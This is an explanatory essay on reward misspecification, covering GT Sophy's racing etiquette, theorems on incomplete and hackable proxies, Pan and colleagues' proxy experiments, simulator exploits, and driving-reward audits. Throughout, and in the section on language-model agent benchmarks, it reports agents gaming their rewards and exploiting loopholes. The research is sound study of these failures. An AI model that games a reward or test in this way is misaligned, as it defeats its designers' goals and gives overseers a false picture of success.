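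In July, the human drivers had also found the agent too aggressive. Takuma Miyazono told *MIT Technology Review* that it went into corners so hard that it pushed people off the track, and that the humans had to hold back. The same agents were too timid in some situations and too aggressive in others, and changing the size of the collision penalty would probably have made one of these faults worse.

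GT Sophy's timidity came largely from its training. It had rarely practised with an opponent 30 to 75 metres ahead, and it relied too much on an input that showed only whether any car was within 75 metres. Its training opponents also couldn't catch up once they fell behind, so it had little practice at being passed. Before October, Sony AI removed that input, added practice situations, trained better opponents and replaced the two policies with one larger network. It also made small changes to the reward, so the improvement did not come from training alone.

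After the October races, Miyazono said that GT Sophy left "just enough space" for his car when they went into a corner side by side.

### The same penalty, different conduct

A penalty for any collision had made the early agents timid, but the October agents trained with such a penalty and raced confidently. MacAlpine and colleagues attribute the difference to greater skill around other cars and a better set of training opponents. The inequality above supports this explanation. If practice cuts the chance of a collision from 10% to 2%, the largest workable penalty rises from 300 points to 1,500. A penalty of 500 would then stop the less practised agent from trying to pass, but not the more skilful one.

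However, MacAlpine and colleagues do not give the weight of the early penalty, and they call the final penalty small, so a lower weight could explain part of the change.

Better information about opponents also helped. An early version of the agent measured the distance to other cars along up to two dozen rays extending from its own car. It could miss a car between two rays, and the distances did not directly show whether a car was slowing down. The final version used lists of the cars ahead and behind, with each one's position, velocity and acceleration. When driving beside an opponent on a straight, this version estimated a good return from continuing straight, even at very close range, and a much lower return from steering into the other car. An agent that cannot distinguish these two cases can avoid the penalty only by staying away from other cars.

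The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that varied the training opponents. The researchers trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them in teams of four against the October GT Sophy at Sarthe. A score of 19.5 was a tie. They also counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that stewards might punish.

- Agents that had trained only against the game's built-in drivers had middling team scores and caused many collisions.
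- Agents that had trained against accident-prone opponents avoided other cars and were not very competitive.
- Agents that had trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents did best on both measures.

An agent learns how risky it is to race closely from the opponents it meets. Accident-prone opponents will hit it however well it drives, so if it is penalized for any collision, it does best to stay away from them. The built-in drivers behaved so similarly that the agent could learn to race closely with them and then misjudge what a different driver would do.

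In a companion experiment, Wurman and colleagues removed either the any-collision penalty or all the collision penalties. Both changes made the agent notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged the resulting policies much too unsportsmanlike. Each plotted result averages ten seven-lap races. The plot's axis for questionable collisions runs to 120 in this experiment and to 50 in the one on opponents, which suggests that removing penalties increased such collisions more than choosing the wrong opponents did.

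A penalty weight that works well for a weak agent therefore may not suit a stronger one, or the same agent after its training opponents change.

### Was the objective good enough?

GT Sophy eventually behaved well, either because the designers had finally specified etiquette well enough or because human choices and favourable conditions made up for an objective that was still incomplete. The referees who reviewed the GT Sophy paper for *Nature* disagreed about which, and the journal published their reports and the replies in a *Peer Review File*.

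One anonymous referee objected that the team had used human expertise almost everywhere, including in the reward, the choice of training opponents and the final choice of policy. Another thought the selection of policies was "quite crucial" to the system's success. Elia Kaufmann, a drone-racing researcher at the University of Zurich, told *MIT Technology Review* that humans were still judging what counted as good etiquette.

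The third referee, J. Christian Gerdes of Stanford University, came to a more favourable view after seeing the October results. He wrote that they showed respect for the etiquette needed to drive safely with humans, and that the reward functions behind such behaviour were far from trivial.

Gerdes had earlier questioned the race conditions, however, because GT Sophy was so much faster than the humans on two of the three tracks that it needed little skill at passing. Once in front, it stayed there. Gerdes suggested racing older versions whose lap times matched the humans'. The team instead raced two similar GT Sophy policies against each other 100 times at Sarthe and counted the passes on each part of the track. The test showed that the agent could pass in many places, but not how it would behave in a long fight with a human of equal speed, when it would have more to gain from forcing its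 way past.

Sony AI told the first peer reviewer that human judgement had been necessary because the objective included an imprecisely specified idea of sportsmanship. It also acknowledged that GT Sophy still tried to pass in Sarthe's final chicane and was penalised for it, although the team had worked hard to discourage this.

The start of the Sarthe race gave the team particular trouble. Eight copies of GT Sophy could get through the first chicane fairly smoothly, but there was always some bumping when humans were in the field. The team tried many variations of the reward, and for the October race it used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres. The GT Sophy car that started in front still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but it recovered to win.

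The experiment on training opponents is the best evidence that selecting policies by hand does not fully explain the results. It used the last policy from each training run, not one picked for good behaviour, and the agents trained with the full reward and mixed opponents still did best on both measures. But people had chosen those opponents for their good behaviour, and the test races were against GT Sophy rather than humans. The reward was good enough to produce acceptable racing once people had chosen suitable training opponents, but it did not define etiquette well enough for the team to do without human judges.

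### Race formats that leave less to judge

Organisers of full-size driverless races have made the problem easier by changing the race. The Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for university teams, ran a passing contest at Las Vegas Motor Speedway in which two cars took turns as attacker and defender. Indy Autonomous Challenge's *Autonomous Challenge @ CES* sets out the rules:

- The defender stays on the inner half of the track and holds an assigned speed to within 5%.
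- The attacker keeps at least 2 metres away sideways, and at least 30 metres away lengthways when the two cars' paths intersect.
- A pass counts once the attacker is 30 metres ahead and has crossed into the inner lane.

The assigned speed rises in steps, for example from 80 to 150 miles per hour, until at least one car fails to pass. The defender has no right to block, and the attacker has the main responsibility for keeping a safe distance, so the rules settle most questions of blame in advance. An engineer can write each of these rules as a constraint on position or speed.

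The drawback of this format is that the defender hardly competes. The format also still requires some judgement, since the race director decides whether a breach was bad enough for disqualification and which car was at fault in a crash.

According to *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024), the second season gave the defender more choice of racing line, which made passing harder. Even with assigned roles, the organisers had to keep refining the rules about who should give way. The revision log of the Indy Autonomous Challenge's *IAC Passing Competition Rules* (2022), written for that season's event in Texas, records "additional right-of-way clarifications" less than three weeks before the final version.

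Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing*, turn a simplified right-of-way rule into constraints for model predictive control. The attacker gains the right of way when it is close enough behind the defender and far enough to one side. The planner stores both cars' positions from the moment the attacker came within the set distance. If $w$ is the space between the defender and the track edge on the attacker's side, and $\bar{w}$ is its value at that moment, the defender must then satisfy

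$$w \ge \min(\Delta, \bar{w})$$

where $\Delta$ is the space the rules require. If $\Delta$ is 3 metres and the defender had 5 metres free, it must leave 3. If it had only 2, it must leave 2, so the rule never obliges it to make room that wasn't there. The attacker remains responsible for avoiding a collision throughout.

An attacker can also plan around an explicit rule. In simulation, the attacker predicted how the rule would restrict the defender and used this to overtake more effectively than planners that ignored the rule. This is legitimate racing, because real competitions use such rules partly to give one driver an advantage, but a planner would exploit a badly drafted rule in the same way.

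*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to define racing etiquette exactly. It formalises a rule from human racing that lets a defender move across only once to block an attacker. The defender counts as blocking whenever it is ahead and the two cars are no more than a car's width apart sideways. It breaks the rule if, over some period, it starts blocking, stops, and starts again.

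The definition takes no account of which car moved. If the defender drives straight and the attacker weaves behind it, the cars go through the same sequence of relative positions, and the defender has broken the rule. The definition also sets no limit on the distance between the cars, so this could happen with the attacker 200 metres back. These gaps may not have mattered in the short simulated duels that Huang and colleagues ran, but an agent trained for long enough with a reward for its opponent's violations might well learn to exploit them. The paper describes how to enforce fairness systematically across different kinds of race as an open question.

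By September 2026, full-size cars were racing without assigned roles. At Imola in Italy, software in five cars decided when to attack and when to defend. WAM's *UAE’s Kinetiz wins A2RL’s first international autonomous car race in Italy* (2026) reports that the leading car, from the Unimore team, suddenly slowed with a technical failure. The PoliMOVE car, which had been within a second of it from the start, hit it from behind, ending both cars' races. Under GT Sophy's rear-end penalty, PoliMOVE would have lost points in proportion to the square of the difference in speed, and Unimore would have lost none. A steward could also consider Unimore's technical failure and whether PoliMOVE had been following too closely.

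## Why optimising an incomplete objective produces unintended behaviour

Every racing objective leaves something out. GT Sophy's rear-end penalty, for example, has no term for a technical failure in the car ahead. Many omissions are harmless, and researchers have used proofs and experiments to find out which ones cause harm and whether that harm grows as agents improve.

### Four ways to get an objective wrong

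Simulated epidemics, traffic and battles provide an example of each:

- The designer leaves out a term. An agent that sets lockdown rules to limit infections and economic damage, with no term for political cost, may impose rules the public will not accept.
- The designer includes the right terms but gives one the wrong weight. A traffic controller meant to reduce both travel time and carbon emissions may accelerate too hard if the penalty for acceleration is too small.
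- The designer measures too little of what matters. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways can improve its figures by pushing congestion onto local streets.
- The simulator permits something that nobody thought to rule out. In the battle game StarCraft II, learning agents ran out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well, and the agents collected the reward.

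The first three examples follow *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which also describes designers who have the right goal but measure it with the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of travel time. These kinds of error overlap, since a missing term is the same as a term with a weight of zero. However, a designer can tune a weight already in the formula but has to notice that a term is missing before adding it.

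### What happens to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when leaving something out of an objective must lead to a bad outcome. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and would like more of each. Resources are limited by the constraint $C(s) \le 0$, so past some point more of one attribute requires less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing its score on that objective.

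If the robot settles in a state that maximises its objective, every attribute left out of that objective is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the original state would not have been the best.

In their example, a content recommender has four attributes, such as advertising revenue and community well-being, whose squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only two attributes, the recommender raises those to 7.1 each and cuts the others to zero, for a total of 14.1.

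Tyre wear is a similar case in racing. Suppose a car saves $p$ seconds a lap compared with gentle driving, and that this uses up $2p^2$ per cent of the tyres' life over a short stint. The team values each second at 10 points and each per cent of tyre life at 1 point. The stint is then worth

$$V(p) = 10p - 2p^2$$

but an agent trained only on lap time is rewarded for the first term alone. The team's best result is 12.5 points, at 2.5 seconds saved. A mediocre agent that finds 2 seconds gives the team 12 points. An expert that finds 6 seconds uses 72% of the tyres' life and leaves the team 12 points worse off than gentle driving would have.

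Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which this kind of loss is certain and has no limit. The attributes must compete for a shared resource, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Changing the world far enough in any direction must also lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can satisfy this last condition, as when each further second saved is worth less to the team, or uses more rubber, than the one before. If the robot keeps improving its score towards the maximum, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

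A race car may not meet these conditions. Smoother driving can save time and reduce tyre wear, so a beginner may improve both at once. The two compete only when the driver can no longer easily improve both. The loss may also be limited. If the car in the example could save at most 3 seconds, the stint would still be worth 12 points.

The theorem also assumes that the omitted attribute has no effect on the score. Worn tyres slow the car on later laps, so an agent trained on total race time would have an incentive to limit tyre wear even without a term for it. But the agent would need a horizon longer than a lap, and GT Sophy's was under ten seconds.

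Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold the attributes omitted from the objective at their current levels, so that any gain in the stated objective is a real gain. A racing team could look for faster laps that wear the tyres no more than current laps do. But the team has to know to hold tyre wear constant, and it is harder to protect an attribute that nobody has noticed is missing from the objective.

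The second remedy is to revise the objective as the robot works. At each revision, the person includes the attributes that then matter most per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot does not waste resources or change the world too much between revisions. In the tyre example, an extra tenth of a second is worth about $(10 - 4p)/10$ points, so an engineer who checked after every small gain would stop at 2.5 seconds. If the robot might waste resources, the only plan that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately.

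*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares specifying an objective to writing a contract. A complete contract is usually impossible or too expensive to write, so the parties sometimes leave gaps on purpose and expect to renegotiate when they know more. The paper suggests that AI researchers should likewise assume an objective will be incomplete and design their systems accordingly.

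### Why no proxy is completely safe

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for almost any simplified objective, an agent can score higher while doing worse on the intended one. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If an agent can choose among all stochastic policies, which may pick actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

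Choosing between policies at random can reveal a conflict between two rewards. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have the same best and worst policies, and each is scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A steady driving policy scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. If the car instead tosses a coin before the race to choose between the best and worst policies, its expected score is 0.5 on both scales. Steady driving therefore ranks above the coin toss on the proxy but below it on the true reward, which makes the pair hackable. This can be avoided for every possible mixture only if each policy has the same score on both scales, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

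A policy that tosses a coin at the start has to remember the result, but Skalse and colleagues also proved the theorem, by a longer argument, for policies that use only the current state. The theorem also holds when we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Both sets contain policies that differ by arbitrarily small changes in any direction, which is enough for the proof.

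If the set of policies is finite, however, and the policies do not all behave alike, any reward function can be paired with another that is not constant, ranks the policies differently, and is unhackable with respect to the first. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, where each cleaned room is worth 1 point to the robot's owner.

If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it misses some of the owner's preferences but never reverses them. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, whereas the owner prefers the other two. As a rough rule, it is safe to leave things out of the proxy when together they matter no more than any single thing that remains.

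A proxy can be hackable in the theorem's sense and still work in practice. A pair of rewards is hackable if a reversal exists anywhere, even between two policies that training would never produce. The definition also counts harmless reversals, such as a policy that earns high true reward but scores badly on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and suggest ignoring reversals that reduce true reward only slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues call it clearly too restrictive. Experiments are needed to show how often training finds a harmful reversal.

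### Nine proxies and larger networks

Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true reward. In the traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars on a busy highway, and simulated human drivers control the rest. In the COVID task, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day in a population based on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies.

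They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. The table shows whether the true reward fell, and whether a sudden change in behaviour caused the drop.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
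| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health cost too small | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts for too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and suddenly with four of those five. Designers wrote these proxies to study misspecification, so the proportion is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

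The clearest case is the highway merge, where the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars join the highway, which slowed traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the on-ramp so that the cars already on the highway, which outnumbered them, never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped cars stayed on the ramp.

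Some invented figures show how both can happen. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 22 metres per second and cover a kilometre in about 45 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second, and the average speed rises to 23.8. Those 20 cover the kilometre in 40 seconds, but the stopped car is still waiting when the run ends at 300 seconds. If that wait counts as its journey time, the average journey time rises to 52 seconds. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, but it can raise the average journey time without limit.

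Pan and colleagues call such abrupt changes phase transitions. The agent behaves acceptably until its network passes a certain size, at which point the proxy reward rises quickly and the true reward drops. A team that tested only small networks and extrapolated from them would miss the change. In the merging task, a network with a single hidden layer of four units drove well enough to serve as the trusted example. One of the researchers labelled policies of various sizes by hand and judged 7 of 23 merge policies problematic, along with 6 of the 13 COVID policies trained without a political cost.

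A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward gave little protection against reward hacking. In most of the tasks, the two were still positively correlated after training, even where reward hacking occurred, though less strongly than at the start. The speed reward at the merge was an exception, because its correlation with the true reward was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues found that these two rewards were positively correlated when the controlled cars drove like people, since higher average speeds clearly went with shorter commutes. The two results are compatible because the correlation depends on the driving behaviour in the sample, and people seldom park on an on-ramp to raise the average speed of traffic.

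### More training, finer control and better information

Pan and colleagues also varied three measures of capability other than network size. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. This appears to be the same proxy that did no harm when they enlarged the network, so a proxy that is harmless under one kind of increase in capability can still cause harm under another.

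In the traffic task, researchers rounded each acceleration command to the nearest multiple of a set step. With smaller steps, the agent could control its cars more precisely, but the true reward fell. In the COVID task, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population, and the true reward fell slightly. The proxy reward stayed about the same in both tasks, so a better proxy score cannot explain the loss. Perhaps the finer controls and better information led the agent to a different policy with a similar proxy score.

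Whether larger networks did worse also depends on what counts as the true reward. The larger COVID agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored badly because restrictions imposed before the public can see many infections may be unpopular, but some governments would prefer its policy.

In the glucose task, the larger agent reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but they found the larger agent's treatment more expensive overall. They scored the agent from the point of view of a patient who cannot afford the safer treatment. Later studies swapped the two measures, using cost as the proxy and health as the true reward.

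### Experiments since 2025

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) returned to the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks. An agent rewarded for average speed again blocked the on-ramp, and one whose reward omitted political cost kept strict lockdowns even when infections were low. The researchers then corrected the rewards using simulated human preferences and trained agents on the corrected versions for longer than before. With the extra training, the agents did as well or better in the traffic and COVID tasks but eventually got worse in the glucose task. Longer training can therefore expose faults that a correction has missed, though it is not harmful in itself.

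*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the weights in these rewards. The COVID proxy gives infections a weight of 10, the level of restrictions 0.1 and abrupt changes 0.01. The true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10. The weights are only a rough guide to importance because the terms use different units, but by the rule from the cleaning robot example, political cost is a dangerous term to leave out.

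Liu and colleagues trained agents to do well under the worst true reward that could plausibly lie behind the proxy. They start with a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ over its behaviour. For a new policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does, they prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\;d$$

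Here $g$ is the gain in proxy reward, and $d$ measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the reference policy's, beyond the difference the gain accounts for. Each reward is in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues used an $r$ of 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. At 0.3, the bound guarantees an improvement only if $g$ is more than 3.2 times $d$, while at 0.9 $g$ needs to be only about half of $d$. A weak proxy therefore justifies only small departures from the reference policy's behaviour. The bound gives no guarantee for actions that the reference policy never takes, which might include parking on the ramp.

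Their agents did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues under the worst plausible reward, and were competitive under the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise an agent for moving away from a base policy, and in all their tasks this produced agents that beat the base policy on the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had less success with the same kind of penalty, which they attribute to their weak reference policies. Similarly, a racing agent that has to stay close to a club driver's habits will struggle to beat a champion.

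### When the simulator is at fault

Even a well-chosen reward can fail if the simulator lets agents avoid the task. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from Baker and colleagues, who trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The playing area had no boundary at first, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers then enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it.

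The agents then discovered faults in the physics, although the reward for finding or avoiding the other team was reasonable throughout. They could push themselves along whether or not they were on the ground, so the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them over the hiders' defences. The hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, so the seekers couldn't use it.

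A restriction that designers add for convenience may also prevent behaviour they did not anticipate. Simulations of walking robots usually restart as soon as the robot falls below a certain height, which saves computing time. Batra and colleagues removed the restart to see which gaits their algorithm would find. They had assumed that a robot could not move forward with almost no foot contact, but the simulated robot fell over at once and slid along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air.

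An agent trained in a learned simulator can also exploit the simulator's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what happens next in the video game Doom, then trained an agent inside those predictions. In some runs, the agent moved so that the predicted monsters never shot a fireball. That policy would fail in the real game because it relied on wrong predictions. The agent also had access to the network's internal memory, which made such errors easier to find. Racing teams that train agents in a learned model of their car could have the same problem if the model overestimates grip in slides that the car has rarely performed.

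Testing on real hardware removes simulation errors, but it doesn't prevent every unintended solution. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kilohertz, and withheld the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. The algorithm found a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that it didn't oscillate steadily. It was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals stayed stable for the two milliseconds of each measurement.

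An exploit can often be fixed in either the reward or the simulator. In StarCraft II, the researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over. They could instead have penalised agents for crossing it, but then they would have had to choose a weight for the penalty.

### Do more capable agents hack more?

The highway merge suggests that they do, as does an experiment with the dungeon game NetHack. Dharna and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to travel several levels down and find a character called the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues gave their agent an extra reward based on a language model's judgement of what looked like progress, and it succeeded in 40% of attempts, a higher rate than any earlier method had achieved.

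The agent stayed on the first level of the dungeon, where it killed and ate a monster called a yellow mould, which made its character hallucinate. Other monsters then changed appearance at every step, and when one of them looked like the Oracle, the game's reward function recorded a success. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that weaker methods had not found this exploit because they explored less.

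In other cases, the problem shrank or disappeared as agents became more skilled. One of the Riverraid proxies rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but steered better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. (Some agents also found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.) GT Sophy also drove less timidly as it became better at driving close to other cars.

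Skill can make a loophole in the reward function less attractive to an agent. In Minecraft, an agent could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on a recipe and quickly closing the inventory. The reward function counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it to make anything else. An agent first trained on a broad range of human play learned this trick and failed to make even a pickaxe. Another, first trained on the opening minutes of human games, when players craft tables and simple tools, avoided this failure. An agent that can already craft real tools and mine with them would give up much larger later rewards by using the trick for a small immediate one.

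Evidence from language-model agents, which work on software rather than control tasks, is also mixed. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger models had a smaller gap between their results on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never reached zero. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found substantially more hacking in models trained further with reinforcement learning. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, hacking rates for seven agents ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%.

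Much of this disagreement comes down to whether the intended behaviour or the best available exploit earns more reward. In Minecraft, crafting real tools earns more, so a perfect optimiser would do that, and only agents that are not yet good enough get stuck on the trick. At the highway merge, a perfect optimiser of average speed would park the cars if that gave the highest average, so improving the agent makes the fault more likely. Skill can also help up to a point and then do harm, as in the tyre example, where the team gains from the first 2.5 seconds and loses from every further tenth.

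Designers seldom know the best available exploit. Nobody had listed eating a yellow mould as a way to find the Oracle until an agent did it. Closing the loopholes that designers do know about still helps. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tightening the environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without making the agents' work less accurate. By contrast, in *BAITBENCH*, instructing agents not to rely on strategies that would fail to generalise lowered the hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points, from a base of more than 50%.

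## Weighing safety, progress and comfort in road driving

Even after closing loopholes, designers must decide how much of one goal to give up for another. In racing, lap times and finishing positions settle most such questions, but a trip to work has no equivalent result. Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers may well disagree about whether a car that arrives two minutes late after a smooth, lawful drive has done better than one that arrives on time after braking hard twice.

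*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard tests of driving software also differ in what they penalise and reward. In CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, running a red light is penalised nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, doesn't score red-light violations, but it penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so a car can raise its score by running a red light.

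### Four goals in one sum

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. Most of the rewards they reviewed add the terms up, sometimes with weights:

$$r = w_s\,r_{\text{safety}} + w_p\,r_{\text{progress}} + w_c\,r_{\text{comfort}} + w_t\,r_{\text{rules}}$$

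The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so a bump at walking pace is penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers scale the penalty with speed. Others also penalise near misses, for example when two vehicles would collide within a few seconds if neither changed course. Progress terms usually reward distance or speed, and some do so even when the car is driving away from its destination. Nine of the reviewed works have no comfort term. Two penalise hard braking, which is uncomfortable but may be the only way to avoid a crash.

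The traffic-rule terms mostly cover staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit. None of the reviewed rewards includes fuel or running costs, and none adapts to the driving context, such as bad weather or a change from city streets to a highway.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used the CARLA driving simulator. It lists sparse rewards, safety guarantees and too little variety in driving behaviour among the persistent problems. More than 80% of the papers use model-free methods, in which the agent has no model of its actions' consequences and learns which risks to take largely from its reward.

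A progress term that looks natural can still score trips badly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) consider rewarding a car for the share of its route that it completes. A taxi that always stops exactly halfway would then score the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, although Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi.

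### Eight checks on a reward function

In the main part of their 2023 paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Knox and colleagues tested rewards that other researchers had used. They gathered all the publications on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from respected autonomous-driving venues, for a total of 19. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study and asked the researchers behind them for details that the papers left out.

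They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, not its outcome | 13 of 19 used shaping, and perhaps 2 more |
| 2. Order of preference | A clearly worse trip scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Tolerance of risk | Driving scores higher than parking at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
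| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents exploit the reward | 1 mild case, none catastrophic |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward omits something that matters | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers tuned the reward until the agent drove well | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or training set-up | 9 of 10 |

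Shaping terms can discourage good driving. One reward penalised lane changes, which would make a car less willing to move away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten papers in the closer study used shaping, but none of them separated it from the true reward or guaranteed that it was harmless, as potential-based shaping would.

The mild loophole was in a racing game, where a reward for staying near the middle of the track kept the car off the fastest line. Knox and colleagues suspect they found no catastrophic loopholes because designers had already noticed them during trial and error and adjusted the weights.

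For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. In the reward from the original CARLA paper, the car gets a point per metre, so on a one-kilometre route it collects about 500 points before the crash. The reward subtracts 2 points for straying fully into another lane. If damage runs from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues report, it subtracts 0.00002 points for destroying the car.

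Applying the checks takes judgement. Abouelazm and colleagues object that nobody can verify by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. They call for automatic methods.

### The crash rate at which parking is just as good

The third check asks how often an agent could crash before its reward favoured leaving the car parked. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip and $p$ the share of trips that succeed. Driving and parking are equally good when

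$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

For every crash, the car then completes $p/(1-p)$ successful trips. Since the crashing trip covers half the route, a route of length $L$ gives a distance per crash of

$$K = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)L$$

If a car earns one point per metre and loses 1,000 points for crashing, a completed one-kilometre trip earns 1,000 points, a crash halfway leaves the car with 500 − 1,000 = −500, and parking earns nothing. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when the probability $p$ of completing the trip is one third. The car then completes one trip for every two crashes on average, which works out to one kilometre driven per crash.

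The car earns 1,000 points per kilometre and loses 1,000 in a crash, so it outscores a parked car if it averages more than one kilometre between crashes, whatever the length of the route. A car that crashed every 1.1 kilometres would still come out ahead. Discounting does not change this threshold as long as the risk per metre is constant.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. The crash penalty would have to be 829 million points for a parked car to outscore every car that crashed more often than that.

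Seven of the nine rewards in the study have no such threshold, because even a guaranteed crash scores higher than parking. One of the other two comes from *LeTS-Drive*, a system for driving through crowds. It subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second, 0.1 for each acceleration or braking action, and $1{,}000\,(v^2 + 0.5)$ for a collision at $v$ metres per second. A car that stays parked for the full two minutes loses 120 points, a successful trip loses about 31, and a crash at average speed loses about 2,342. (The paper's appendix prints 515.71 for the crash, but its final result follows from the larger figure.) Driving and parking therefore score the same at a success rate of 96.2%, or about 25 successful trips per crash. Because the trips are only 40 metres long, that is one crash every 1.02 kilometres.

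The last reward function, for crossing intersections, gives 1 point for getting across, and subtracts 10 for a collision and a small amount for time taken. Its threshold is one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most collisions per kilometre. They estimated how often these drivers would crash when drunk by multiplying their usual risk by 37. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by staying parked. The comparison is rough, because short trips through junctions and crowds are riskier per kilometre than ordinary driving, but that can hardly explain a factor of 2,000. Knox and colleagues exempt one of the nine rewards, which was written for the racing game, from road-safety standards.

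A much higher crash penalty could teach an untrained agent to stay still, as it did with GT Sophy. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its proper value.

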